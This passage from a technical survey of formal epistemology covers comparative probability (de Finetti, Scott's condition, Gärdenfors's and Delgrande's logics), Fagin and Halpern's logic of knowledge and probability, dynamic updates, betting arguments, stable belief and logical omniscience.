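No event has a weight between 17 and 20, so we can swap {4} and {1, 3} without disturbing any other comparison. Quasi-additivity then requires the same swap when we add outcome 2, outcome 5 or both to each event. These pairs have weights 33 and 36, 39 and 42, and 55 and 58, and again no event lies between the members of any pair. After the four swaps the events still form a single ranking, so comparability and transitivity hold. Quasi-additivity also holds, because we have reversed exactly the comparisons that reduce to {4} against {1, 3} once we remove shared outcomes.

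The agent's ordering is close to one given by a probability function. If the outcomes have probabilities 4/36, 8/36, 5/36, 9/36 and 10/36, the two events in each row of the table are equally likely, and the probabilities never reverse the agent's ordering of two events. Edelman and colleagues report that such an approximation always exists for five outcomes but not always for six. De Finetti's conjecture is true for four or fewer outcomes.

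### Scott's condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, which Dana Scott simplified in 1964. Two lists of events A₁, …, Aₙ and B₁, …, Bₙ are balanced if every outcome belongs to exactly as many events on one list as on the other. An event may occur more than once on a list. Scott's condition is:

If the lists are balanced and Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i < n, then Bₙ ≽ Aₙ.

Any ordering that agrees with a probability function satisfies this condition. The probabilities in two balanced lists add up to the same total, so if A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁ are at least as probable as B₁, …, Bₙ₋₁ respectively, Aₙ cannot be more probable than Bₙ. In the counterexample, the condition and the last three rows of the table require {4} ≽ {1, 3}, which contradicts the first row.

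Transitivity and quasi-additivity are special cases of Scott's condition. Transitivity uses the lists A, B, C and B, C, A, and quasi-additivity uses the lists A, B ∪ C and B, A ∪ C. According to Edelman and colleagues, de Finetti's conditions imply every instance of Scott's condition with two or three comparisons, so an ordering that satisfies de Finetti's conditions can violate Scott's only in an instance with four or more.

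To show that the condition is sufficient, we treat the weights of the outcomes as unknowns. Each comparison A ≽ B requires the weights in A to add up to at least as much as those in B, and A ≻ B requires them to add up to more. Together these requirements form a system of linear inequalities. If the system has no solution, then positive whole-number multiples of some of the inequalities add up to 0 > 0, as in the completeness proof for linear inequalities. Listing each comparison as many times as its inequality is multiplied gives balanced lists, because the unknowns cancel, and at least one of the listed comparisons is strict. Putting that comparison last violates Scott's condition. So if the condition holds, the system has a solution, and dividing the weights by their total gives a probability function.

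### Why an agent should care

Scott gave no reason why a rational agent should count how often each outcome occurs on two lists. Snow gives one using a task in which an agent sees several pairs of events and picks one event from each pair, aiming for as many true picks as possible. An agent with the ordering above picks the more likely event in each row of the table and expects the four picks to do better than the four rejects. But whichever outcome occurs, as many picks as rejects are true. For example, two of each are true if the outcome is 1. In the usual betting arguments for probability, the agent loses money. Here, if each true pick pays a dollar, the agent loses nothing but expects an advantage that is impossible.

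Some orderings rank an event by its single most plausible outcome and so violate quasi-additivity. Snow does not infer that an agent with such an ordering is irrational. A mechanical translation turns the comparisons in these orderings into those of an ordering that agrees with a probability function. In Snow's view, the instruction to rank events by "credibility" is too vague to yield the laws of probability, which have to come from a specific task.

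Snow also offers a condition on the agent's reasoning instead of the results. When people compare "A or B" with "C or D", they may weigh A's lead over C against D's lead over B. If such leads can be ranked consistently, the counterexample cannot arise, because its comparisons imply a cycle. In that cycle, outcome 1's lead over nothing is greater than 4's lead over 3, which is greater than 2's lead over 1, which is greater than the lead of {3, 4} over 5, which is greater than 1's lead over nothing.

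### The logics of Segerberg and Gärdenfors

Krister Segerberg in 1971 and Peter Gärdenfors in 1975 turned Scott's condition into axioms. Let □φ, "φ is certain", be short for φ ≽ ⊤, where ⊤ is a tautology. The comparative language can then say that two lists of sentences are balanced, by listing the ways in which equally many sentences on each could be true. For the lists φ₁, φ₂ and ψ₁, ψ₂, it says that one of six cases is certain to hold: all four sentences are true, all four are false, or exactly one φ and one ψ are true, which can happen in four ways. The axiom for lists of length n is

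[φ₁, …, φₙ and ψ₁, …, ψₙ are balanced ∧ (φ₁ ≽ ψ₁) ∧ … ∧ (φₙ₋₁ ≽ ψₙ₋₁)] → (ψₙ ≽ φₙ).

Gärdenfors's system has this axiom for every n. Its other axioms are the tautologies, comparability, φ ≽ ⊥ (where ⊥ is a contradiction), ⊤ ≻ ⊥, and an axiom that lets certainly equivalent sentences replace each other in comparisons. Its rules are modus ponens and the step from a theorem φ to □φ.

Gärdenfors's language allows comparisons inside comparisons, so each world has its own probability measure. The proof of weak completeness is a filtration, which builds a finite model for any consistent sentence θ:

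1. Take the finitely many sentences that occur in θ, along with their negations. The worlds are the maximal consistent subsets of this finite set, so each world has a sentence that describes it, and each set of worlds has a disjunction that describes it.
2. Extend each world w to a maximal consistent set w⁺ of the whole language. Let w rank one set of worlds at least as high as another if w⁺ contains the corresponding comparison between their descriptions.
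3. If two lists of sets of worlds are balanced, the system proves that their descriptions are balanced. By the axioms, the ranking at w satisfies Scott's condition.
4. Scott's theorem supplies a probability measure for w that agrees with the ranking. A comparison in θ is then true at w exactly when w contains it, so θ is true at the worlds that contain it.

The logic is not strongly complete. Cleo, who throws an infinitely fine dart, thinks that hitting the midpoint is more likely than ⊥, and that hitting each of infinitely many other points is at least as likely as hitting the midpoint. Any finite set of these opinions fits some probability function, but no probability function fits them all.

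Segerberg's logic has a separate necessity operator, so it can distinguish what an agent assigns probability 1 to from what the agent takes to be necessary. In that logic, Cleo could assign probability 0 to a hit on the midpoint and still count it as possible.

### Is the infinite list avoidable?

Segerberg called the balance axiom "formidable". Its number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the lists. There are 6 cases for length two, 70 for length four, which is the length the counterexample needs, and 184,756 for length ten.

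*Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* proves that no finite set of axiom patterns can replace the list if the rules remain the ordinary ones. The proof uses orderings found by Peter Fishburn. For every m from 6 up, he found an ordering on m outcomes that meets de Finetti's conditions but violates Scott's condition, and every violation involves at least m − 1 different comparisons. An axiom pattern with k letters tests only k events at a time, and k events divide the outcomes into at most 2ᵏ groups. For any finite set of valid patterns, if m is large enough, every part of Fishburn's ordering with that few groups agrees with a probability function. The ordering therefore satisfies all the patterns in the set, even though no probability function agrees with the whole ordering.

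A stronger rule of proof avoids the infinite list. John Burgess's polarization rule lets a proof assume that a new basic sentence splits a given event into two equally likely halves. In effect, the agent may toss a fair coin and compare events such as "outcome 1 and heads". Write 1h and 1t for outcome 1 with heads and with tails. The four comparisons then give:

- {4h} is less likely than {1h, 3h}
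- {2h, 3h} is less likely than {1t, 4h}
- {1h, 5h} is less likely than {3t, 4t}
- {1t, 3t, 4t} is less likely than {2h, 5h}

Now no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so quasi-additivity lets us combine the four comparisons into one, in which the event {1h, 1t, 2h, 3h, 3t, 4h, 4t, 5h} is less likely than itself. In general, a few tosses supply enough copies of each outcome to imitate any sum of probabilities. The rule, quasi-additivity and the basic axioms together form a complete system. But the rule brings back the coins that de Finetti's conjecture did without, and Snow doubts that they belong in a purely subjective account of belief.

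### Comparing sequences of sentences

Delgrande and colleagues avoid the infinite list by changing the language. In their logic, ≽ relates finite sequences of sentences. The formula

φ₁ ⊕ … ⊕ φₙ ≽ ψ₁ ⊕ … ⊕ ψₘ

is true if the probabilities of the φs add up to at least those of the ψs. The sequences may have different lengths and may repeat a sentence. Comparability and transitivity now apply to sequences, and the main new axioms are:

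- The order of the sentences in a sequence makes no difference.
- If Φ₁ ≽ Ψ₁ and Φ₂ ≽ Ψ₂, then Φ₁ ⊕ Φ₂ ≽ Ψ₁ ⊕ Ψ₂.
- If ⊤ ⊕ Φ ≽ ⊤ ⊕ Ψ, then Φ ≽ Ψ.
- If φ and ψ certainly exclude each other, then φ ⊕ ψ ≈ φ ∨ ψ.

These axioms let us cancel any sentence δ, not just ⊤, from both sides. To do this, we add ¬δ to each side, replace δ ⊕ ¬δ with ⊤, and remove ⊤.

The counterexample now has a short refutation. Adding the last three comparisons in the table and splitting each event into its outcomes gives

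1 ⊕ 4 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 4 ⊕ 2 ⊕ 5 ≽ 2 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 4.

Cancelling one copy of each outcome leaves 4 ≽ 1 ⊕ 3, so {4} is at least as likely as {1, 3}, which contradicts the first comparison. The same reasoning proves Gärdenfors's axiom for every n. The logic is sound and weakly complete, and the completeness proof again uses a filtration and a theorem of Scott's.

Repeating sentences also lets the language express numerical claims. "Rain is at least twice as likely as cold" is R ≽ C ⊕ C, and w(R) ≥ 0.7 becomes a formula with ten copies of R on the left and seven copies of ⊤ on the right. Delgrande and colleagues prove that, without nesting, their language expresses exactly what the linear inequalities of Fagin and colleagues express. Their formulas can be much longer, because the number one million takes seven digits in Fagin and colleagues' language and a million copies of a sentence in theirs.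 Delgrande and colleagues call their logic qualitative because the axioms of its proof system presuppose no arithmetic, whereas Fagin and colleagues take the valid inequalities as given.

Delgrande and Renne gave a further motive in the 2015 conference version, also called *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*. One can read the conditional "if φ, then normally ψ" as saying that φ ∧ ψ is more likely than φ ∧ ¬ψ. Unlike Adams's conditional, this conditional does not obey the rule And. If someone rolls a fair die, "four or lower" and "three or higher" are each more likely than not, but their conjunction is not.

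### What comparisons cost and what they leave out

*Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* suggests that banning sums of probabilities is an artificial restriction, because satisfiability is NP-complete with or without them. Allowing sums makes the language more expressive and the axioms simpler.

Plain comparisons leave out much of the information in a probability function. If the only basic sentence is R, an agent who gives it probability 2/3 and one who gives it 3/5 accept exactly the same comparisons, but only the first accepts R ≈ ¬R ⊕ ¬R. Comparisons can convey numbers if the language can describe enough events that the agent considers equally likely. For example, if the agent thinks that exactly one of ten lottery tickets will win and that each is equally likely to, then "rain is at least as likely as a win for one of the first seven tickets" means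 that rain has probability at least 0.7.

Comparing conditional probabilities adds more expressive power, but only when the conditions differ. The claim that φ is at least as likely as ψ, both given χ, amounts to (φ ∧ χ) ≽ (ψ ∧ χ). Comparisons with different conditions can force irrational probabilities. Suppose A ∧ B is as likely as its negation, and A given B is as likely as B. Then P(B)² = P(A ∧ B) = 1/2, so P(B) = 1/√2. Comparisons of unconditional probabilities never force irrational values, and any consistent formula made of them has a model in which one formula is more likely than another exactly when it is true at more worlds.

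Satisfiability for comparisons of conditional probabilities with different conditions is ∃ℝ-complete, as it is for polynomial inequalities. Zoltan Domotor proposed axioms for such comparisons in 1969, but *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* identifies an unjustified step in the proof that they suffice. The paper repairs the proof only for two outcomes and leaves the general case open.

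### Agents who cannot compare everything

Comparability is the most demanding of de Finetti's conditions because it requires an agent to rank every pair of events, and five outcomes already give 496 pairs. It also prevents the agent from leaving a pair unranked when information is missing, which is a sensible response. In the bag of 100 marbles with 30 red ones and an unknown split between blue and yellow, an agent has no reason to call red at least as likely as blue, or blue at least as likely as red. The agent can still judge "blue or yellow" more likely than red.

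*Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2021) presents a logic called SP for agents with a single probability measure and a logic called IP ("imprecise probability") for agents with a set of measures. In IP, φ ≽ ψ is true if every measure in the set gives φ at least as high a probability as ψ. Comparability, the axiom that either φ ≽ ψ or ψ ≽ φ, is not valid in IP, but removing it from SP leaves a system that is incomplete for IP.

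Suppose an agent thinks {1, 3} at least as likely as {2, 4}, and {1, 4} at least as likely as {2, 3}. Adding the two inequalities gives 2p₁ ≥ 2p₂ for every measure in the set, so {1} ≽ {2} must be true. With comparability, Scott's condition proves this. If {1} ≽ {2} were false, {2} ≻ {1} would be true, and listing it twice with the two assumptions would give balanced lists that violate the condition. Without comparability, the agent might have no view on how {1} and {2} compare. IP therefore needs a stronger axiom, which allows the pair in the conclusion to occur any number of times on the balanced lists. IP's completeness proof uses a representation theorem that Shiri Alon and Ehud Lehrer published in 2014.

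An ordering can also have gaps when it comes from a single probability measure. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) considers an ordering in which A ≻ B requires A to be more than k times as probable as B. Suppose k is 2, and Ann gives "rain only" probability 0.3, "neither rain nor cold" 0.2 and "cold only" 0.1. The first two are unranked because neither is more than twice as probable as the other, and so are the last two. But "rain only" ranks above "cold only" because it is three times as probable. Being unranked is therefore not the same as being equally likely, because then "rain only" and "cold only" would be equally likely too.

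A counting condition again characterises these orderings, but the counts are weighted. With k = 2, A ≻ B means P(A) > 2P(B), so it contributes one copy of A and two copies of B. Denying B ≻ A means 2P(A) ≥ P(B), which contributes two copies of A and one of B. A set of comparisons with at least one strict inequality is impossible if every outcome occurs at least as often among the Bs as among the As. For each rational k, the language of plain comparisons can express every instance of this condition, and the paper presents the resulting axioms as a direct route to a complete logic of "k times more likely".

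## One language for an agent's knowledge and degrees of belief

In the marble example, the agent knows that the marble is red, blue or yellow, and assigns probability 0.3 to red and no particular probability to blue. The languages so far can express the probability but not the knowledge. Fagin and Halpern put both into one language in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability* (1994). They started from the logic of linear inequalities, wrote wᵢ(φ) for the probability that agent i assigns to φ, and added the sentence Kᵢφ, "agent i knows φ". Any sentence can occur inside Kᵢ or wᵢ, so Kᵢ(wᵢ(R) ≥ 0.7) is a sentence.

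As with the certainty operator B, Kᵢφ is true at a state of a model if φ is true at every state that agent i considers possible there. Here the states divide into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same group, so Kᵢφ → φ, Kᵢφ → KᵢKᵢφ and ¬Kᵢφ → Kᵢ¬Kᵢφ are valid.

Each agent also has a probability space at each state s, consisting of a set of states (the sample space), the collection of its subsets that have a probability, and a measure μ. The sentence wᵢ(φ) ≥ r is true at s if the set of states in the sample space where φ is true has measure at least r. If that set isn't measurable, its inner measure is used instead. The sample space can be smaller than the set of states the agent considers possible, and its size affects what the agent can be said to believe.

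### An unknown bit and a fair coin

Karl receives a bit, 0 or 1, and nothing determines how likely each value is. He then tosses a fair coin and looks at it. He will do action s if the coin agrees with the bit (heads with 1, tails with 0), and action d otherwise. Iris watches but sees neither the bit nor the coin. Before Karl acts, she considers four states possible: (1, heads), (1, tails), (0, heads) and (0, tails).

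Pacuit and Sack (2009), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, present three ways to give Iris probabilities. The table shows the value of w at the states.

| Iris's sample space | Heads | Bit is 1 | Karl does s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| The two states with the actual bit | 1/2 | 1 or 0 | 1/2 |
| The actual state alone | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

If the sample space contains all four states, only the coin's outcomes have probabilities. If "Karl does s" had one too, so would the state (1, heads), where the coin lands heads and Karl does s, and then the bit would also have a probability. The inner measures of "bit is 1" and "bit is 0" are both 0, which represents complete ignorance about the bit. But the inner measure of "Karl does s" is also 0, although Iris can work out that the coin agrees with the bit half the time, whatever the bit is.

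**The states with the actual bit.** Iris now knows that s has probability 1/2, because s has that probability at all four states. The bit has probability 1 or 0 of being 1, and she does not know which. In this model, w measures chance relative to the bit Karl received, and Iris's opinions are what she knows about that chance.

**The actual state alone.** This model describes the situation after the coin has landed. Iris knows only that the probability of heads is either 1 or 0.

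Halpern and Mark Tuttle explained such choices in 1993 by asking who is on the other side of a bet. Iris can safely accept even odds on s if her opponent knows the bit but has not seen the coin. An opponent who has seen the coin will offer the bet only when Iris will lose, so no odds on s are safe.

### Conditions that link knowledge and probability

Fagin and Halpern considered five optional conditions on models, which Perry lists with their axioms in *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge*. In the table, α is any linear inequality about wᵢ or the negation of one.

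| Condition | What it requires | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | i's sample space contains only states that i considers possible | Kᵢφ → wᵢ(φ) = 1 |
| Objectivity | all agents have the same probability space at a given state | an inequality about wᵢ implies the same one about wⱼ |
| Uniformity | i has the same probability space at every state in the sample space | α → wᵢ(α) = 1 |
| State-determined probability | i has the same probability space at every state that i considers possible | α → Kᵢα |
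| Measurability | every sentence has a probability, not just an inner measure | wᵢ(φ ∧ ψ) + wᵢ(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = wᵢ(φ) |

Consistency prevents agents from giving positive probability to something they know to be false. The converse of its axiom is not valid, because an agent can give a statement probability 1 without knowing it. For example, in the model that uses the actual bit, "bit is 1" has probability 1 at two of the states, but Iris does not know that the bit is 1.

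All three models of Iris satisfy consistency and uniformity. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) explains uniformity as the condition for cases where a choice without probabilities, such as the choice of the bit, divides the states into groups, each with its own measure. The model with all four states is the only one with state-determined probability and the only one that fails measurability. If Karl's sample space contains only the actual state, because he has seen everything, only the third model is objective.

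State-determined probability is the natural condition if w stands for degrees of belief, because it implies that agents know their own probabilities. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* extends this condition and the consistency condition to measures of plausibility that need not be probabilities.

### The completeness proof

The axioms are those for knowledge, those for linear inequalities and probability with w attached to an agent, and those for whichever conditions the models satisfy. Each such combination is sound and weakly complete. Pacuit and Sack prove it for the case with measurability by a filtration, like the one for Gärdenfors's logic of comparisons. The states are again the maximal consistent subsets of the sentences that occur in a consistent sentence θ and their negations. The rest of the proof has four steps:

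1. Agent i considers y possible at x if x and y contain the same sentences of the form Kᵢφ.
2. Let ŷ be the sentence that describes the state y. By additivity, the system proves that wᵢ(φ) is the sum of wᵢ(ŷ) over the states y that contain φ.
3. Fix an agent i and a state x, and treat each wᵢ(ŷ) as an unknown weight. The inequalities that x contains or denies then form a system of linear inequalities. If it had no solution, x would be inconsistent, by the argument about atoms in the logic of linear inequalities. Any solution serves as the measure for i at x.
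4. As before, each sentence that occurs in θ is then true at exactly the states that contain it, so θ has a model.

The consistency condition requires the measure at x to give no weight to any state y that i does not consider possible at x, and the axioms guarantee this. For any such y, some formula Kᵢφ belongs to exactly one of the sets x and y. If it belongs to x, then x proves KᵢKᵢφ, so wᵢ(Kᵢφ) = 1. Since ŷ contradicts Kᵢφ, wᵢ(ŷ) = 0. If Kᵢφ belongs to y instead, the same reasoning applies to ¬Kᵢφ.

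*Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) notes that every logic in Fagin and Halpern's family has the finite model property, meaning that any satisfiable sentence has a finite model. For some of them, deciding validity is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case it takes a number of steps exponential in a power of the sentence's length.

### Sentences about what an agent will believe after learning

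The language so far describes an agent at one moment. To describe learning, logicians add an operator [A], where [A]B means "after the agents learn A, B is true". Learning A removes the states where A is false and conditions every probability measure on A. If A is false, nobody can learn it, so [A]B counts as true.

Reduction axioms turn sentences with this operator into sentences without it. *Dynamic Hypersequents for Public Announcement Logic* (2025) lists those for knowledge:

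- [A]p ↔ (A → p), for a basic sentence p
- [A]¬B ↔ (A → ¬[A]B)
- [A](B ∧ C) ↔ ([A]B ∧ [A]C)
- [A]KᵢB ↔ (A → Kᵢ[A]B)
- [A][B]C ↔ [A ∧ [A]B]C

Probability needs one more, which is the ratio formula for conditional probability in another form. If wᵢ(A) > 0, then

[A](wᵢ(B) ≥ r) ↔ (A → wᵢ(A ∧ [A]B) ≥ r·wᵢ(A)).

The right side is linear in wᵢ, so the static language can express it. A separate axiom has to cover the case wᵢ(A) = 0, where the ratio is undefined.

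These axioms let us push each operator inwards until it reaches the basic sentences and disappears, so every sentence about later beliefs is provably equivalent to one about present beliefs. If the original sentence is valid, so is its translation, which the static system already proves. The system with these axioms is therefore complete too, and we don't need to construct new models to show this.

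Perry illustrates the axiom with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that does not hide it. Let Cᵢ be "the car is behind door i", with probability 1/3 for each i, and let O be "the host opens door 2". The host must open door 2 if the car is behind door 3 and can't if it is behind door 2, so w(C₃ ∧ O) = 1/3 and w(C₂ ∧ O) = 0. If the car is behind door 1, nothing is known about which of the other two doors he opens.

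1. [O](w(C₃) ≥ 1/2) ↔ (O → w(O ∧ C₃) ≥ 1/2·w(O)) (reduction)
2. w(O) = w(C₁ ∧ O) + w(C₃ ∧ O) ≤ 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 (probability axioms)
3. w(O ∧ C₃) = 1/3 ≥ 1/2·w(O) (from 2)
4. [O](w(C₃) ≥ 1/2) (from 1 and 3)

So switching to door 3 is never worse than staying, whatever the host's habits. If the host picks at random when the car is behind door 1, then w(O) = 1/2 and the car is behind door 3 with probability 2/3.

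Line 1 can use C₃ in place of the axiom's [O]C₃ because opening a door does not move the car. This replacement can fail for sentences about beliefs. Let A be "it will rain, but Ann gives rain a probability below 0.9". Ann gives rain probability 0.7, so A is true if it will rain. Once she learns A, she gives rain probability 1, so A becomes false.

Recent work extends this method. In *QBism Logic* (2026), an agent learns a sequence of outcomes, each of which must have positive probability when it occurs. The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of its first part times the probability of the rest after the agent learns that part, so statements about beliefs after any sequence reduce to statements about present beliefs. Once an agent gives R probability 1, further conditioning cannot lower that probability, but a hedged announcement such as "R might be false" should. In *Belief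 Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) present a logic without numbers in which such an announcement can weaken beliefs about the facts, and reduction axioms again make the logic complete.

Evidence may also change a probability without making anything certain. Jeffrey's rule sets P(φ) to a new value and leaves the probabilities conditional on φ and on ¬φ unchanged. Bayesian conditioning is the case where the new value is 1. Borja Macías and colleagues define this rule for their six-valued logic and prove that the order of updates can matter. This also happens in classical probability. If Ann raises her probability of rain to 0.9 and then her probability of cold to 0.8, she ends with 0.92 for rain and 0.80 for cold. In the opposite order, she ends with 0.90 and 0.82.

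The formula [A](w(C) ≥ r) is a true or false statement about the probability of C after an update on A. It is not a conditional whose own probability is P(C given A), so the operator does not revive Stalnaker's hypothesis. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) considers conditionals that are true when C holds at all the closest worlds where A is true. Their probability matches the result of a Bayesian update only when there is a single closest world.

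### Evidence without a starting probability

Conditioning needs a probability to start from. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (Halpern and Pucella, 2003) describes a coin that is either fair or double-headed, with no probability given for either possibility. If we treat the choice of coin like Karl's bit, an observer knows only that the probability of heads on the next toss is either 1/2 or 1. That is still all the observer knows after a hundred heads in a row, although those tosses strongly favour the double-headed coin.

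Halpern and Pucella therefore added a term for the weight that an observation lends to a hypothesis. This weight is the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses. A hundred heads in a row give the double-headed coin a weight of 1/(1 + 2⁻¹⁰⁰). Multiplying each hypothesis's weight by its prior probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior probabilities. If someone draws the coin at random from a barrel with one double-headed coin and a billion fair ones, they should still give "double-headed" a probability of only about 0.001 after 20 heads in a row.

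A complete axiomatization of these weights needs more than the requirement that they add up to 1 for each observation. Suppose there are two possible observations and three hypotheses, with weights 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 for one observation and 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 for the other. If these weights came from actual probabilities, we could multiply each observation's weights by some total to recover its probabilities under the three hypotheses, and the two probabilities under each hypothesis would add up to 1. The first two hypotheses require totals of 4 and 0, but with those totals the probabilities under the third hypothesis add up to 2. The complete system has an axiom stating that suitable totals exist, so its language includes quantifiers over numbers ("there is a number such that"). Satisfiability is NP-complete for the part of the language without these quantifiers.

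### Prices that avoid a sure loss

The axioms of a complete logic of this kind imply every constraint that its models impose on an agent, but they do not explain why a rational agent should satisfy those constraints. De Finetti gave a reason based on bets. Suppose an agent names a price for each of several sentences and will buy or sell, at that price, tickets that pay 1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The agent is open to a sure loss if some finite set of these trades loses money at every world. De Finetti proved that the prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they extend to a probability function.

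One direction has a short proof. If a probability function agrees with the prices, the expected gain from any set of trades is 0, so the gain cannot be negative at every world.

Conversely, if no probability function agrees with some finite set of prices, then the linear conditions on the weights of the atoms have no solution. An opponent can use the multipliers that refute these conditions as the number of tickets of each kind to trade. For example, an agent who prices p and p → q at 2/3 each must price q at 1/3 or more, as proved in the logic of linear inequalities. If the agent prices q at 0.3, an opponent can sell the agent the tickets on p and p → q, buy the ticket on q, and gain at least 0.03 whatever happens.

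The theorem also covers infinitely many prices, since an infinite set of exact prices agrees with some probability function if each of its finite parts does. The 1/n set lacks this property because it contains the strict inequality w(p) > 0. The theorem supports additivity only for finitely many events, not Kolmogorov's infinite version, because each sure loss involves finitely many trades.

Colin Howson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among those who tie probability closely to logic, read the theorem as a result about consistency. This reading answers the objection that losing money is a practical misfortune rather than a defect in one's opinions, and that an agent can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever opponent. Prices express judgments about which bets are fair. Trades that are each fair cannot add up to a certain loss, so prices that allow one cannot all be fair,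 whether or not anyone trades. An assignment of prices is inconsistent if no probability function agrees with it, just as an assignment of truth values to some sentences is inconsistent if no world agrees with it. On this reading, the completeness theorem for linear inequalities adds a proof procedure. For fractional prices, the system refutes w(φ₁) = p₁ ∧ … ∧ w(φₙ) = pₙ exactly when the prices p₁, …, pₙ allow a sure loss.

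Howson's reading concerns opinions held at the same time, whereas Lewis's betting argument for conditioning requires trades at two times. Ann's probability for cold given rain is 4/7. Suppose she plans to price cold at 0.4 if she learns that it will rain. An opponent sells her a ticket on cold for 4/7, called off if it does not rain, and plans to buy it back for 0.4 if she learns of rain. That costs her 6/35 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The opponent also sells her 6/35 of a ticket on rain at her price of 0.7. She then loses 0.12 whether or not it rains. Since she can change her mind without contradicting herself, the argument is a stronger objection to announcing such a plan than to changing her opinion later.

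### Belief, high probability and the lottery

People also believe things without attaching a number to them. The Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, is that an agent should believe φ exactly when the agent's probability for φ is above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, we can define "i believes φ" as wᵢ(φ) > 0.95, and the logic already determines how such beliefs behave.

In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has probability 0.99 of losing, so the agent believes of each one that it will lose. The agent is also certain that one of them will win. These 101 beliefs cannot all be true. The agent believes that the first four tickets will all lose, which has probability 0.96, but not that the first five will, which has probability 0.95. So when belief is defined by a threshold, an agent can believe two sentences without believing their conjunction. Raising the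 threshold does not help, because a larger lottery recreates the problem for any value below 1, and a threshold of 1 would leave people with very few beliefs.

In 2013 Hannes Leitgeb proposed keeping the rule that an agent believes the conjunction of any two propositions it believes, and requiring more than high probability for belief. A proposition is stable if its probability stays above the threshold after the agent learns anything consistent with it that has positive probability. The agent believes whatever follows from the strongest stable proposition. In the lottery, suppose a proposition rules out one ticket as the winner but allows another. If the agent learns that one of those two won, the proposition's probability falls to 1/2, so it isn't stable. The agent therefore doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose.

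*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, by Krzysztof Mierzewski (2025), works out how these beliefs change with evidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.55 and Ann's four worlds have weights 0.4 for rain and cold, 0.3 for rain only, 0.1 for cold only and 0.2 for neither. The strongest stable proposition excludes only "cold only", so Ann's only belief about the weather is that it will not be cold without rain. If she learns that it will rain, the probability of "rain and cold" rises to 4/7, or about 0.57. This makes it stable, so she comes to believe that it will be cold.

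The standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after its three founders, forbids this. Under AGM, an agent who learns something compatible with their beliefs should only add it and draw the consequences, and Ann's old belief together with "rain" does not entail "cold". Stable belief is designed to agree with first conditioning and then deriving the new beliefs from the result. Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin had shown that, under plausible assumptions, no AGM method always agrees with that procedure.

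The resulting logic is weaker. Suppose three runners have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of having won a race. An agent who learns that the winner was the favourite or the second runner believes that the favourite won, since the favourite's probability is now 4/7, which exceeds the threshold of 0.55. The same holds if the agent learns that the winner was the favourite or the third runner. But when all three could have won, the agent believes nothing about who won. This violates Or, one of the six rules of system P, under which the agent would still believe that the favourite won. Mierzewski characterized these methods of revision exactly, using a counting condition like Scott's, so describing these all-or-nothing beliefs still takes much of the arithmetic of probability.

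Stable belief also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose Ann's states record both the weather and which of 100 lottery tickets wins, independently of the weather. Each of her four worlds then splits into 100 equal parts. Any proposition that leaves out even one part is no longer stable, so Ann stops believing even that it will not be cold without rain, although she has learned nothing about the weather.

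### Agents who see every logical equivalence

Every agent in these models gives probability 1 to every tautology, gives logically equivalent sentences the same probability, and knows everything that follows from what it knows. No real person meets these conditions, and this mismatch is called the problem of logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Formal Epistemology* gives the example of someone who finds it extremely probable that they have hands, but cannot recognise a complicated tautology as one. It seems reasonable for this person to be less confident of the tautology than of having hands, but that violates the axioms.

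One reply is that the axioms describe an ideal, and state what an agent's opinions commit the agent to rather than what the agent has worked out. Howson's reading fits this well, since a set of beliefs can be inconsistent without anyone having noticed. But an ideal gives little guidance to someone who must decide how much to stake on a sentence that is either a tautology or a contradiction when they cannot tell which. The only coherent price is 1 if it is a tautology and 0 if it is a contradiction. Naming 0.5 seems more sensible than guessing 1, even though 1 may be coherent and 0.5 cannot be.

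The other reply is to weaken the axioms. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that coherence should depend only on the logical facts the agent knows. In 1983 Daniel Garber kept the axioms and added a basic sentence E for "A entails B", whose truth the agent may be unsure of. A constraint, w(A ∧ E ∧ B) = w(A ∧ E), makes the agent treat E as an entailment. Garber's agents can learn that A entails B and raise their confidence in A as a result, but they are still certain of every tautology built with the connectives.

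Logan (2026), in *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic*, models a related kind of ignorance. An agent has a program whose behavior is fixed, but the program is too complex for her to survey. If she is 60% sure that one part does its job and 60% sure that another does, it follows only that she should be at least 20% sure that a program combining them does its job. Logan puts the probability measure on the different ways the parts might behave, and proves the logic complete with one infinitary rule. The agent can be unsure what the parts do, but she must be certain of anything that follows from the logic of programs alone. Borja Macías and colleagues change to a non-classical logic, but the agent must still recognize all of that logic's laws.

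The axioms are easy to weaken too far. If models may include unrestricted "impossible" states, where a sentence can be true and its equivalent false, then any assignment of numbers from 0 to 1 to sentences has a model. A complete system for those models would impose almost no constraint on the agent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) weakens de Finetti's condition instead. Its agent sets prices for all sentences, including unproved mathematical ones, and revises them every day. The only requirement is that no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Such an agent may misprice a tautology for a long time, but in the limit its prices form a probability function.

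## Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

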